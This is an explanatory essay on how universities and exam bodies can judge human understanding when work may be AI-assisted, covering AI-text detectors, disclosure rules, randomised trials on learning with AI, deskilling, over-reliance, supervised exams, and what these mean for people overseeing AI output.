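# Assessing human competence when any output could be AI-assisted, and lessons for overseeing AI

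## Why finished work no longer shows what its author understands

Assessment means judging what a person knows or can do from evidence they supply. In universities and many professions, much of that evidence has long been finished work, such as essays, programs, problem sets and reports. Generative AI (software that writes text, code or mathematics on request) has weakened this evidence, because a person can now submit competent work without having done the thinking behind it. Institutions first responded with bans, detection software and declarations of AI use. Many have since put more weight on supervised exams, oral exams and records of how the work was done. Organisations that ask people to check and approve AI output face a related problem, because a person can also approve work without understanding it.

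### Assessment as an inference

Nobody can observe understanding directly, so an examiner infers it from the work a person hands in. In *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper on university mathematics, Osano (2026) describes this as a chain: a competence important to the course, a task meant to call on it, a performance the examiner can see, and an inference from that performance back to the competence.

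Suppose a student in a first statistics course has to analyse a hospital's data on recovery times under two treatments. She cleans the data, fits a regression model (an equation that estimates how recovery time varies with treatment, age and other factors) and hands in a report that earns a high mark. Strictly, the mark assesses only the report, but the university also wants it to be evidence that she understands statistics, and a future employer will read it that way too.

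Validity is how well a result supports the claim based on it. Reliability is how consistent a result is across examiners, questions and occasions. If a second examiner gives the hospital report nearly the same mark, and the student's report on another data set scores about as well, the marking is reliable. But if an AI system did the analysis both times, the marks are very weak evidence of what she understands.

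Her unaided competence is what she can do or explain without AI help, such as why she left out eleven patients or what would go wrong if a few recovery times were extremely long. Her assisted performance is the quality of what she produces with AI help. Osano rewrites the last part of the chain so that student competence plus AI assistance yields the observed performance. The examiner sees only the total, and a strong student with no help can hand in the same six pages as a weak student with a lot of help. The report may still be good evidence that she can deliver a sound analysis with the tools analysts now use, and Osano does not conclude that assisted work is meaningless. But the report is weak evidence that she understands regression, and an examiner who wants to claim that she does needs other evidence.

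Finished work was an imperfect sign of understanding even before AI. Osano argues that mathematics departments tested procedure, such as carrying out an integration, as a proxy for understanding because procedure was easy to set and mark and understanding was hard to test. Even a correct answer to a question that looked conceptual might not show understanding, since students routinely learn to state the formal definition of a limit without being able to use it in a proof. Still, correct working used to be fair evidence that the student could at least carry out the procedure.

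### What AI can now produce

Chatbots generate credible answers to almost any written assignment within seconds, according to AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026). Fleming and Harrison-Graves, of England's higher education regulator and the sector body Advance HE, accept in *Making AI work for students* (2026) that students can use AI to complete some current assessments without showing the knowledge and skills they are meant to test.

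Programming courses have also had to adjust. *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (2026) describes an introductory course that in 2023 treated looking at other people's code as misconduct. By spring 2026, the course expected and encouraged AI use in all work and had dropped the two exams that once carried 40% of the grade. It now relies partly on reflective writing, on the grounds that a model can imitate a student's first-person account of their process but cannot honestly supply one. That is true, but an examiner reading the reflection has the same trouble telling an imitation from an honest account. *Toward AI-Resilient Assessment in Computer Science Courses in an AI-Native World* (2026) proposes that teachers state what AI achieves on a programming task, give a baseline grade to submissions that only match it, and reserve higher grades for measured improvement. This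 is a sensible way to grade assisted performance, but it does not measure what students can do unaided.

Osano's mathematics example is a first-year definite integral. AI supplies the substitution, the integration by parts and the written working in seconds. Osano's warning about errors on harder problems rests on benchmarks from 2023, and current systems are far stronger. The hospital assignment combines writing, coding and mathematics, and a current model can do all of it from the data file and the assignment sheet.

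Most students do not use AI to replace their work entirely. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) cites a UK survey in which 94% of undergraduates reported using generative AI for assessed work, while the share who put AI-generated text straight into a submission rose from 3% in 2024 to 12% in 2026. The typical submission therefore mixes the student's own work with AI assistance, which matters a good deal for detection.

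Grades offer some indirect evidence that AI is replacing students' own effort. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) discusses two studies of university records. Hausman and colleagues followed roughly 36,000 students in Israel and estimated that AI raised average grades by 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100 in courses graded mostly on take-home work. Chirikov found that the share of A grades at a large American public university rose by about 13 percentage points, with no change in the share of Cs, Ds and fails. Both studies attribute the rise to AI replacing effort on unsupervised work. However, the Israeli effect is small and depends on modelling choices. Randomised trials compare assisted work with later unaided work more directly.

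### Bans

*From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 41 research sources and 55 policy documents to see how institutions have responded. Only 4 of the 55 documents prohibit AI by default, but this share cannot be generalised to universities. Nearly half the documents come from the United Kingdom, and about ten are publisher or editorial policies that govern authors rather than students. Ansari also counted documents rather than institutions, so Oxford appears three times, with one document that prohibits AI, one that permits it within limits and one that leaves the matter to staff. A language model proposed the codes and one person finalised them, with no second coder. The figures also cover only stated policy, which may differ from what teachers do.

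Nobody is present to enforce a ban on AI in unsupervised work. Dawson, Bearman and colleagues (2024) point out a less obvious problem in *Validity matters more than cheating*, which is that when an institution sets a rule students will probably break, examiners still interpret marks as if everyone had kept it. If the statistics course forbids AI and half the class uses it anyway, the examiner reads every polished report as unaided work, and the students who obeyed look weaker than they are. The marks are then less valid than if the course had openly acknowledged that AI was available.

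Ansari notes that bans can also shut out students who depend on assistive technology. According to *Toward AI-Resilient Assessment*, a 2026 study in *Science* based on responses from 95,513 students at 20 American research universities argues for reform discipline by discipline instead of blanket bans or universal detection.

### AI-text detectors

An AI-text detector estimates from a text alone whether a machine wrote it. It can flag human writing as AI (a false positive) or miss AI writing (a false negative). Many detectors measure how predictable the wording is, on the theory that people write less predictably than machines. People who write in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and repeat the same constructions, as Do points out, so their prose can look machine-made.

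The best-known evidence that AI detectors misjudge human writing comes from a 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues, which Do recounts. On average, seven detectors wrongly flagged as AI-generated 61% of 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English proficiency exam. The same tools did far better on essays by American pupils writing in their first language. In another 2023 test, which Ansari cites, none of 14 tools reached 80% accuracy. Do also mentions a study that found no false positives among 160 genuine student assignments, so even the older results were mixed.

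In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available AI detectors on the original and edited versions of 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers, taken from a professional editing service. The author and content of each manuscript stayed the same, and only the style changed. For originals from before ChatGPT, false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the detector. Human editing raised the AI score on some detectors and lowered it on others, which suggests that the scores partly measure polish. The false-positive rates were so extreme partly because the researchers applied one cut-off to every detector. They tested no commercial products, and one of the three works at the editing firm.

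The best current tools are much better than this. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports low false-positive rates for two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on application essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. The rates rose markedly when the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts as AI use. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested trained detectors alongside general-purpose models given only a prompt and a document. Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts. Of 9,687 English documents with trustworthy human authorship, Pangram flagged none and Carbon flagged one. Carbon flagged a larger share, 0.5%, of recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human, but some of those flagged may have been AI-written. One of the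 researchers works at Pangram Labs, which is less of a concern because competing tools also did well.

The false-positive rate decides what a flag is worth. Imagine 1,000 essays, of which 120 are entirely AI-written, and a detector that catches 97% of those, or about 116. At a false-positive rate of 61%, it also flags about 537 of the 880 genuine essays, and most of the accused are innocent. At 1%, the rate Turnitin reported when it launched its detector, it flags about 9, or one accusation in fourteen. At 0.01% it would probably flag none. Vanderbilt University did a similar sum in 2023. It had run about 75,000 papers through Turnitin the year before, worked out that 1% would mean some 750 wrongly flagged papers, and switched the tool off. (The sum treats nearly all the papers as genuine, so 750 is an upper estimate.)

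It follows that the blanket statement "detectors do not work" is out of date for long English texts that a model wrote from start to finish. Ansari's judgement that detection is unreliable rests on the 2023 tests, and the results from Desai and colleagues appeared three weeks after the review. Several problems remain all the same:

- **Mixed work.** When a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the prose, the leading models in Desai and colleagues' sample identified the prose correctly only 77% to 81% of the time. There is not even an agreed answer to check against. Some benchmarks count a text as AI prose after a model has changed about 2% of its words, whereas Pangram requires heavier editing.
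- **Short or unusual texts.** *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) found that a single cut-off gives very different false-positive rates for different kinds of writing, and advises against basing any decision about a person on a short-text detector alone. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes anecdotal evidence that detectors and people alike mistake autistic writing for AI.
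- **Evasion.** Constantin (2026), in *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point*, reported in June that "humanisers", programs that disguise AI text, were beating detectors.
- **Proof.** A plagiarism checker can produce the copied source. A detector has no such source to show, and Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, warns that a university relying on its score can lose in court. Goldbach spent a decade building plagiarism-detection tools. Newer models do give reasons for their verdicts, but a list of stylistic habits is a long way from a matched paragraph.

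Even a perfectly accurate detector of AI-written text could not show whether a student understands her work. Suppose the statistics student asks a chatbot which model to fit and what the results mean, then writes it all up in her own words. A detector would correctly label her prose human, but the examiner still wouldn't know whether she understands regression. Desai and colleagues tested whether models can recognise AI ideas behind human prose. Accuracy ranged from 30% for Gemini 4 Argon to 98% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so this too may become detectable. But an examiner can't tell from where an idea came from whether the student now understands it.

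Institutions had largely turned away from detectors before these results came out. In Ansari's collection, 32 documents don't address detection. Of the 23 that do, 16 reject detectors, 5 accept a score only as an indicator, 1 relies on lockdown conditions instead, and 1, from United Arab Emirates University, requires staff to use them.

### Disclosure statements

A disclosure statement is a student's declaration of whether and how they used AI. Seventeen of Ansari's 55 documents centre on disclosure, but they differ widely on what it should include. Some call for a general acknowledgement, others call for a list of every tool and its purpose, and the University of Toronto calls for an appendix of prompts and outputs.

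Many students do not comply with disclosure rules. At one UK business school, 74% failed to complete a mandatory declaration on the coursework coversheet. In a survey of 94 respondents at a Brazilian law faculty, 71% said they do not indicate in their work when they have used AI. But only about 65% of the respondents reported using AI at all, so some of the 71% presumably had nothing to declare. Both figures come from single institutions. Ansari suggests that disclosure may have value in principle but yield little information in practice, which seems fair.

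Even with full and honest disclosure of AI use, an examiner could not tell how much a student understands. A student who reports "I used a chatbot to check my regression code" may have understood every correction or pasted them in without understanding them.

### Validity before cheating

Dawson and colleagues argue that cheating is wrong because it breaks the connection between a mark and a student's ability, which makes it a problem of validity. Drawing on earlier work by Bouville, they find two other common explanations incomplete. One is that cheating gives some students an unfair advantage, but where a course marks everyone against a fixed standard, one student's undeserved grade should not lower another's. The other is that cheating keeps the cheater from learning, but universities do not punish part-time jobs, which also take time from study. Cheating is only one cause of invalid marks.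 An exam that some disabled students cannot take on fair terms also misrepresents what those students can do.

On this view, AI use becomes unacceptable when it undermines the claim the university wants to make, and the fault lies more with the design of the assessment than with the student's character. If the hospital assignment exists to show that the student can interpret a regression, and a model interpreted it, she gets no credit for that part. Dawson and colleagues regard this as ordinary marking, not punishment, because she has not yet shown the ability. They also say an institution has to argue for validity, with evidence from several tasks, occasions and assessors. Checking for AI can weaken that argument, because when a detector flags some essays, examiners may grow too confident about the rest. Dawson and colleagues think an assessment that depends on students not using AI, but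 cannot stop them, is not much use for high-stakes decisions.

Curtis, whose 2025 article Ansari discusses, rejects that last step. He thinks universities need tasks that allow limited use of AI, and he would enforce the limits with several imperfect kinds of evidence, including detectors. Ansari replies that a limit on unsupervised work means little without a further check on the student. Better detectors help Curtis's case somewhat, since they catch wholesale copying, but his limits would have to control partial use, where detection is weakest.

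Who did the work still matters when validity comes first, because the claim on a transcript is about a particular person and somebody has to establish that the reasoning was hers. Dawson and colleagues grant that graduates without the promised abilities devalue their peers' degrees and may be unsafe at work, and they would still respond differently to a student who persistently outsources assignments. Honesty is a separate concern, since a student who falsely signs that a report is her own has deceived the university, however well she understands it. But inquiries into authorship and validity can reach different conclusions. A student who understands regression thoroughly but let a model draft her report would be found at fault in an authorship investigation, yet she might well pass if examiners checked validity by questioning her about the analysis. The argument is conceptual, and Dawson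 and colleagues offer no trial showing that universities that adopt it certify students more accurately.

### The same question for overseers

An overseer is a person responsible for judging, correcting or approving what an AI system produces. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not fully check alone. Some checking takes little effort, but Osano observes that other checking requires close to the competence needed to do the work itself. Suppose the statistics student now works at the hospital, where an AI system analyses the recovery data and she signs off the result. Her signature looks the same whether she followed the analysis closely or read the summary and trusted it, so it doesn't show whether she understood the analysis.

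## Experiments that compare assisted work with unaided understanding

An experiment can directly test what a person understands, which a polished report or a signature does not reveal. Researchers have some people work with AI and others without it, score the work of both groups, then test everyone without AI. For the AI group, the first score measures assisted performance and the second measures unaided competence.

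Learners who work with AI may never acquire a skill, and many randomised trials have tested whether they do. Experienced professionals may lose a skill they had, though the best-known evidence for this is a single observational study. Either group may be unable to tell that this has happened, and findings on how well people judge their own skills are mixed.

Most of these studies report differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread. A gain of 0.2 SD would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile.

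### Better practice, worse exams

For *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave high-school pupils AI tutors during maths practice and then tested them without AI. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place at a large school in Turkey in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute sessions. Some classes had no AI. Others had either "GPT Base", which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, or "GPT Tutor", which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but offered teacher-designed hints instead of solutions.

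During practice, grades were 48% higher with GPT Base than with no AI, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. On the exam, the pupils who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely removed this loss, but its users' lead in practice did not carry over to the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have thought both AI groups were far ahead.

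Bastani and colleagues attribute the result to pupils using GPT Base as a "crutch". The loss is smaller than 17% may sound. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) put it at 0.19 SD, enough to move a pupil from the median to about the 42nd percentile. The GPT Base trial covered one school, a few sessions and a model that made mistakes that current models would not. Better models could shrink or increase the loss, because pupils would meet fewer wrong answers but would also have less reason to work anything out for themselves.

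Other trials have also found that AI can improve people's assisted work without improving their unaided understanding. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, describes a set of trials with 1,222 participants in which AI improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 SD. The decline occurred mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. The review also covers a 2025 experiment by Fan and colleagues with 117 participants. ChatGPT raised their essay scores but made no detectable difference to how much they learned, so a marker who took the better essays as a sign of greater knowledge would have been wrong.

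A more famous study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), offers weaker evidence. Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. The ChatGPT group showed weaker connectivity between brain regions and had more trouble quoting from essays they had just written. Critics have objected to the small sample, and only 18 people returned for the final session, in which participants switched between writing with ChatGPT and writing unaided. Weaker connectivity during the task also does not by itself show that people will know less afterwards, since one would expect a person's brain to do less when a tool does part of the work.

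### Learning to program with an assistant

Anyone who supervises AI-written code must be able to read it, find errors and judge whether its design makes sense. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether developers gain these abilities when they learn with AI. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio. Half had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and would write the whole solution on request. All 52 then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

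The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of 0.74 SD. (Shen and Tamkin give this as 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%.) The AI group was not significantly faster on average, but everyone in it finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. In an exploratory breakdown, the gap was widest on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own. If so, developers with AI got less practice in the skill a reviewer needs when AI-written code is wrong.

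Shen and Tamkin had trouble keeping the comparison group from using AI. In an early pilot, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did in a second pilot with stricter warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings.

The recordings also revealed six ways of using the assistant:

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
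|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Asked it again and again to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

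The people who scored 86% and those who scored 39% all let the assistant write the code. They differed in what they asked it afterwards, and the finished programs would not show that difference.

These groups are tiny, however, and as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* points out, participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able, and might have scored well however they used it. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so the study did not measure what people would remember a month later. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and asked everyone to work as fast as they could, which may have encouraged shortcuts. However, Anthropic, whose fellows programme supported the research, notes that participants knew a quiz would follow. The study also used a chat assistant, which is a dated tool for programmers. Shen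 and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with coding agents, which need fewer questions from the user, but they did not test any.

### A trial in which AI helped

Contractor and Reyes ran a similar experiment and got the opposite result. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Some could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool, with no special safeguards, while the rest could use only ordinary sources. On a test taken without AI straight afterwards, the AI group scored 6.7 percentage points higher (0.27 SD). A week later, they were still 5.1 points ahead (also 0.27 SD).

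Part of the immediate gain may not be learning. Students in the AI group broke the rules more often during the first test, and Contractor and Reyes roughly estimate that this could account for about a third of their lead. The more important limitation is that the session held study time almost constant. Students doing ordinary coursework can use AI to finish early, and so may learn more per minute but less in total. Contractor and Reyes therefore do not conclude that wider use of AI would raise learning overall.

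They also compared ways of using AI. Judging from the chat logs, about half of the AI users worked with it, mostly by asking it to explain things, and about a third had it do the work for them. Among those who had it do the work, essay quality rose by 0.54 SD while they had AI, but the gain almost disappeared (0.02 SD) when they wrote unaided a week later. The test scores are less clear. A week later the gain was 0.29 SD for students who had asked for explanations and 0.19 SD for the others, and neither gain was statistically significant at the 5% level. As with the programmers, the students chose how to use AI, so the groups may have differed to begin with.

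The Turkish trial is therefore better evidence that the kind of help matters. Bastani and colleagues decided which pupils got plain ChatGPT and which got the guarded tutor, so the difference in exam results cannot come from keener pupils choosing the better tool.

Contractor and Reyes also compare their result with 22 other estimates from 13 randomised experiments. On average, AI raised learning by 0.18 SD. Losses tended to occur where AI could do the practice for the learner, and gains where it acted as a coach. Many of the experiments tested systems that researchers had adapted for teaching, so the average can't be generalised to all chatbots, but it is evidence against the blanket claim that people who use AI fail to learn.

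### Tutors over a whole term

An hour in a laboratory is a poor stand-in for a university course. Two trials from 2026 covered real courses, and they too disagree.

Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, randomised access to an AI tutor among 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at a large American public university. When they compared sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations (SD) and participation in the course's online learning system by 0.90 SD. Across all courses, grades fell by 0.29 SD, which was significant only at the 10% level. Students whose parents did not go to university appeared to lose more.

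Liu and colleagues suggest that the tutor drew students away from existing learning activities. That seems plausible, but final grades are a less direct measure of unaided competence than an exam. Grades can include coursework, and where they include participation, a fall in participation would lower them even if students had learned just as much. Some students may also have logged in less because the tutor gave them what they would otherwise have looked up. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, discusses the trial alongside a more hopeful study by the same researcher, in which a little maths practice with AI seemed to help struggling middle-school pupils.

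In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) let instructors design their own AI tools and tested them with 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. The researchers randomly assigned classes to use their instructor's design immediately or wait a term. The designs included coaches that answered questions with questions, practice tutors and role-plays with simulated clients. Most instructors required students to attempt a problem before seeing an answer. Scores on exams without AI, most of them supervised and on paper, rose by 0.32 SD when the researchers compared students and by 0.26 SD when they compared classes.

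This is the largest of the trials described here and one of the few to measure learning properly over a full term. Its margins of error are still wide, running from almost no effect to more than 0.5 SD, because statistical precision depends on the number of classes rather than the number of students. The results may also be biased, because instructors in classes that used AI removed the scores of students who did not consent to share their data, about a fifth on average. If those students were weaker than their classmates, and the comparison classes kept the scores of similar students, the benefit would look larger than it was.

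Li and colleagues credit the gain to instructors' knowledge of their own students. Their trial can't confirm this because no class received a tool designed by someone else. The instructors had also volunteered and had technical support from the research team. The trial does establish that AI in a course need not lower unaided exam scores. Two of its many co-authors, Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, also worked on the Turkish experiment.

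Results from other purpose-built tutors range from neutral to good:

- *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (2025) reports that access to an AI tutor raised exam performance by 0.23 SD among 334 university students.
- *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring for the GRE, an American admissions test for postgraduate study, and found equivalent gains from AI and human tutors.
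- Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tested more than 6,000 middle-school pupils a week after they had practised maths. The best results came when AI help was part of a system that made pupils master one exercise before moving on, but the gains were only marginally significant.
- Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, found that two years of Khan Academy practice with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, produced gains much like those of the same practice without AI.

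The Khanmigo result is less reassuring than it looks, because pupils used the tutor too little for it to do them much harm or good. Nearly every pupil tried it, but the typical pupil wrote to it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

Together, the trials strongly support the claim that people often fail to acquire a skill when AI does the exercises meant to teach it, but not the broader claim that AI use prevents learning. If the statistics student hands in a good AI-assisted report, she may have learned less than her classmates, the same amount, or more.

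### Whether experts lose skills

A study of learners cannot show that anyone has lost a skill, because learners did not have it to begin with. The same goes for some studies of professionals. Shen and Tamkin cite an experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without technical training did data science with AI and could not maintain the same standard without it. Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an "exoskeleton". The consultants could do more while they used it, then returned to their original level.

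The main evidence of actual loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to highlight suspicious growths on the screen. They compared colonoscopies from the three months before AI arrived with those the doctors did without AI afterwards. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and 22.4% of 648 patients after it, a fall of six percentage points.

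Several things other than loss of skill could explain the result. The patients seen before and after AI was introduced were different people, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who never received AI, so anything else that changed over those months could have had an effect. Critics noted that the centres carried out nearly twice as many colonoscopies after AI arrived, and busier doctors may have had less time to look. Three months also seems a short time for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to forget how to recognise a growth.

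A change in attention would fit the timing better. A doctor used to a machine that points things out may search less carefully when it is off. That would be just as dangerous for the patient, but the remedy might be quite different, since habits of attention may come back faster than lost knowledge. The study can't separate the two explanations. Contractor and Reyes describe its findings as "patterns consistent with deskilling", and the data support little more than that. Separating them would take a trial that randomly assigns experienced doctors to work with or without AI for a long period and then tests them all unaided.

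### Whether people can tell

If people knew how much they had learned, an institution could learn something about their understanding by asking them. The evidence on whether people do know is inconsistent, partly because researchers have asked them about different things.

In the Turkish trial, pupils who used AI overestimated how much they had learned, and the magazine Knowledge at Wharton notes that this included high achievers. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, developers who had used AI correctly reported learning less than those who had not. The Middlebury students underestimated their scores. A week after the session, they guessed that they had answered about 37% of the test questions correctly, whether or not they had used AI, when the true average was 51%.

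The Middlebury students also estimated how much difference AI made. Those who had used it put its benefit at 3.8 percentage points, close to the measured 5.1. Those who had not used it thought it would have raised their scores by 25 points. Direct experience seems to have made the estimates more accurate, but it doesn't always. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2025 study by Becker and colleagues of experienced open-source programmers, who expected AI tools to make them 24% faster. Afterwards they believed they had been about 20% faster, but measurements showed they had been 19% slower. Current tools are much better, so they may no longer slow programmers down. The programmers' failure to notice the slowdown is harder to dismiss, because they were judging familiar work they had just finished.

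Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, asked students and staff at a German institute to solve maths problems and let them use ChatGPT. On the hardest problems, participants' belief that their answers were correct exceeded their accuracy by about 35 percentage points. The study cannot show that AI made them overconfident, because it was a pilot with between 21 and 36 people in each round and no comparison group, and people also misjudge hard problems without AI.

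Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested whether people notice when an AI system is wrong, which is closer to an overseer's job. Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered short reasoning puzzles that tempt people towards a quick wrong answer. They could consult an AI assistant that had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell 15 points below that of people who had no assistant. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even when it had misled them.

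This is over-reliance, meaning that people accepted AI output they should have rejected. Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender". The setting exaggerates how often it would do harm, because a current model would rarely get such puzzles wrong unless told to, so a person who always deferred to it would do well on average. But the reason to have a person oversee a model is to catch those rare errors.

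The people who accepted wrong answers may still have been able to find the errors. A little arithmetic is enough to check most of these puzzles, and some of those people would presumably have got the right answer on their own. In another of the experiments, Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and told them how they were doing. Overall accuracy improved, but faulty advice still lowered it. An unaided exam would miss this problem, because a person can know enough to catch an error and still not use that knowledge when an answer is already on the screen.

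## Supervised exams, and deciding which work to supervise

An exam taken without help can show whether a person knows something, but not whether she will use that knowledge. An assessment is secure when its conditions give good grounds to believe that she worked without unauthorised help, which usually means having someone watch her. Supervision is expensive and poorly suited to some kinds of work, so universities have to decide which work to supervise as well as how.

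### What supervision has to control

Supervisors (invigilators in Britain, proctors in America) must control four things. They must check that the person taking the exam is the person whose name will go on the result. They must limit the materials she has, including software, and stop her communicating with anyone outside or with an AI system. They must also control time, both how long she has and whether she could have seen the questions beforehand.

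| | Exam hall | Test centre | Locked-down computer | Remote proctoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Identity** | Staff check ID and may know the students | Staff check ID at the door | No control unless someone is in the room | Candidates show ID to a webcam |
| **Materials** | Staff watch the desks, which is hard in a large hall | Candidates leave belongings outside and use the centre's machines | Software blocks other programs, but only on that machine | Cameras cover part of the room |
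| **Communication** | Staff can spot phones and whispering, but not every hidden device | Much the same, usually with fewer people per room | Software blocks the network, but only on that machine | A helper or second device can stay out of view |
| **Time** | Everyone starts together | Candidates often sit on different days, so questions can leak | Software starts and stops the exam | Leaks are as likely as in a test centre |

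A locked-down computer does little to prevent AI use on its own, because the student can put a phone next to it. It is much more useful in a supervised room. The statistics student could use proper software to analyse a real data set, which she can't do with pen and paper, without having access to the internet.

In remote proctoring, a person or a program monitors a candidate at home through a webcam, a microphone and a recording of her screen. Ansari leaves it off his list of methods that provide assurance because there is little peer-reviewed evidence that it detects misconduct, and because it controls the candidate's surroundings instead of giving evidence of her reasoning. The first reason is a good one, but the second also applies to an exam hall, where invigilators control only the surroundings and the questions have to provide the evidence of reasoning. Remote proctoring has also drawn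 complaints about fairness and privacy. GradPilot's *Is Remote Testing Ending?* cites work by Yoder-Himes and colleagues (2022) on bias in proctoring software. It also cites *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University*, a 2022 case in which a federal judge found that scanning a student's bedroom before a test was an unreasonable search.

In-person supervision is better but does not prevent all cheating. Ansari cites work by Lancaster and Clarke on contract cheating (paying someone else to do the work), which found that even invigilated exams are not a complete safeguard. In a FindLaw article, Steve Addicott of the test security firm Caveon describes cheating rings that photograph in-person and online exams with hidden cameras. The photographs are valuable because other people may get the same questions hours or days later.

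Smart glasses make this harder. They look much like ordinary glasses but can contain a camera, a microphone, and a speaker or small display. In principle, a wearer could send a question to an AI system and receive the answer while appearing only to read the paper. An exam board that bans smart glasses still has to allow ordinary ones, so staff have to inspect each pair and know what to look for, which will get more difficult as the electronics shrink. It is hard to tell how common this kind of cheating is, since successful cheats go unnoticed. Smart glasses reduce the advantage of an exam hall but don't remove it, because a student there has to carry a hidden device past staff and use it in front of them, whereas a student at home can open a second laptop.

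### Why two large exam bodies went back to test centres

Professional and admissions tests moved online during the pandemic, and some of the bodies that run them have since moved them back in person. ACCA, a global accountancy body, stopped selling remote sittings of its on-demand exams on 4 November 2025 and moved its scheduled exams into centres from March 2026. It made exceptions for countries with no exam centre and for one diploma in sustainability. ACCA attributes the change to concerns about the security of remote exams "as technology evolves".

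City AM's *Accountancy body reverts to in-person exams over AI cheating fears* quotes ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, as saying that cheating systems were outpacing the safeguards and that technology, led by AI, had brought the problem to a "tipping point". ACCA's explanation contains no figures on cheating. City AM also notes that the UK's accounting regulator was already calling cheating in professional exams a "live" issue in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Another accountancy body, ICAEW, had said that reports of cheating were still rising, yet it continued to allow some online exams.

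According to PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn*, some students planned to watch the March 2026 pass rates to see whether they fell. They barely moved. OpenTuition's *ACCA pass rates* allow a comparison with March 2025 on four papers:

| Paper | March 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Taxation | 55% | 53% |
| Financial Reporting | 49% | 50% |
| Performance Management | 42% | 45% |
| Financial Management | 50% | 50% |

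PQ Magazine's *The ACCA March pass rates are in* reports that the pass rate for Audit and Assurance did fall to 43%, its lowest since December 2023. The pass rates don't show that cheating was rare, because ACCA says the vast majority of students already chose centres, so the change affected few people. If a tenth of candidates had sat remotely and a fifth of those had passed only by cheating, ending remote exams would lower the overall pass rate by two percentage points, which is no more than the ordinary variation between sittings. We could learn more if ACCA published separate pass rates for remote and centre candidates.

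The Law School Admission Council (LSAC) made a similar change to the LSAT, which most applicants to American law schools take. Since August 2026 nearly everyone has had to take it in a centre. Krinsky's *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security* gives LSAC's two reasons, better security and fewer technical problems, and adds that testing in centres is "not a panacea". The change followed a scandal over businesses that sold cheating services to remote test takers in mainland China, according to ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal*. LSAC suspended the test there after October 2025 because, as Krinsky explained, it had no in-person testing in China to fall back on.

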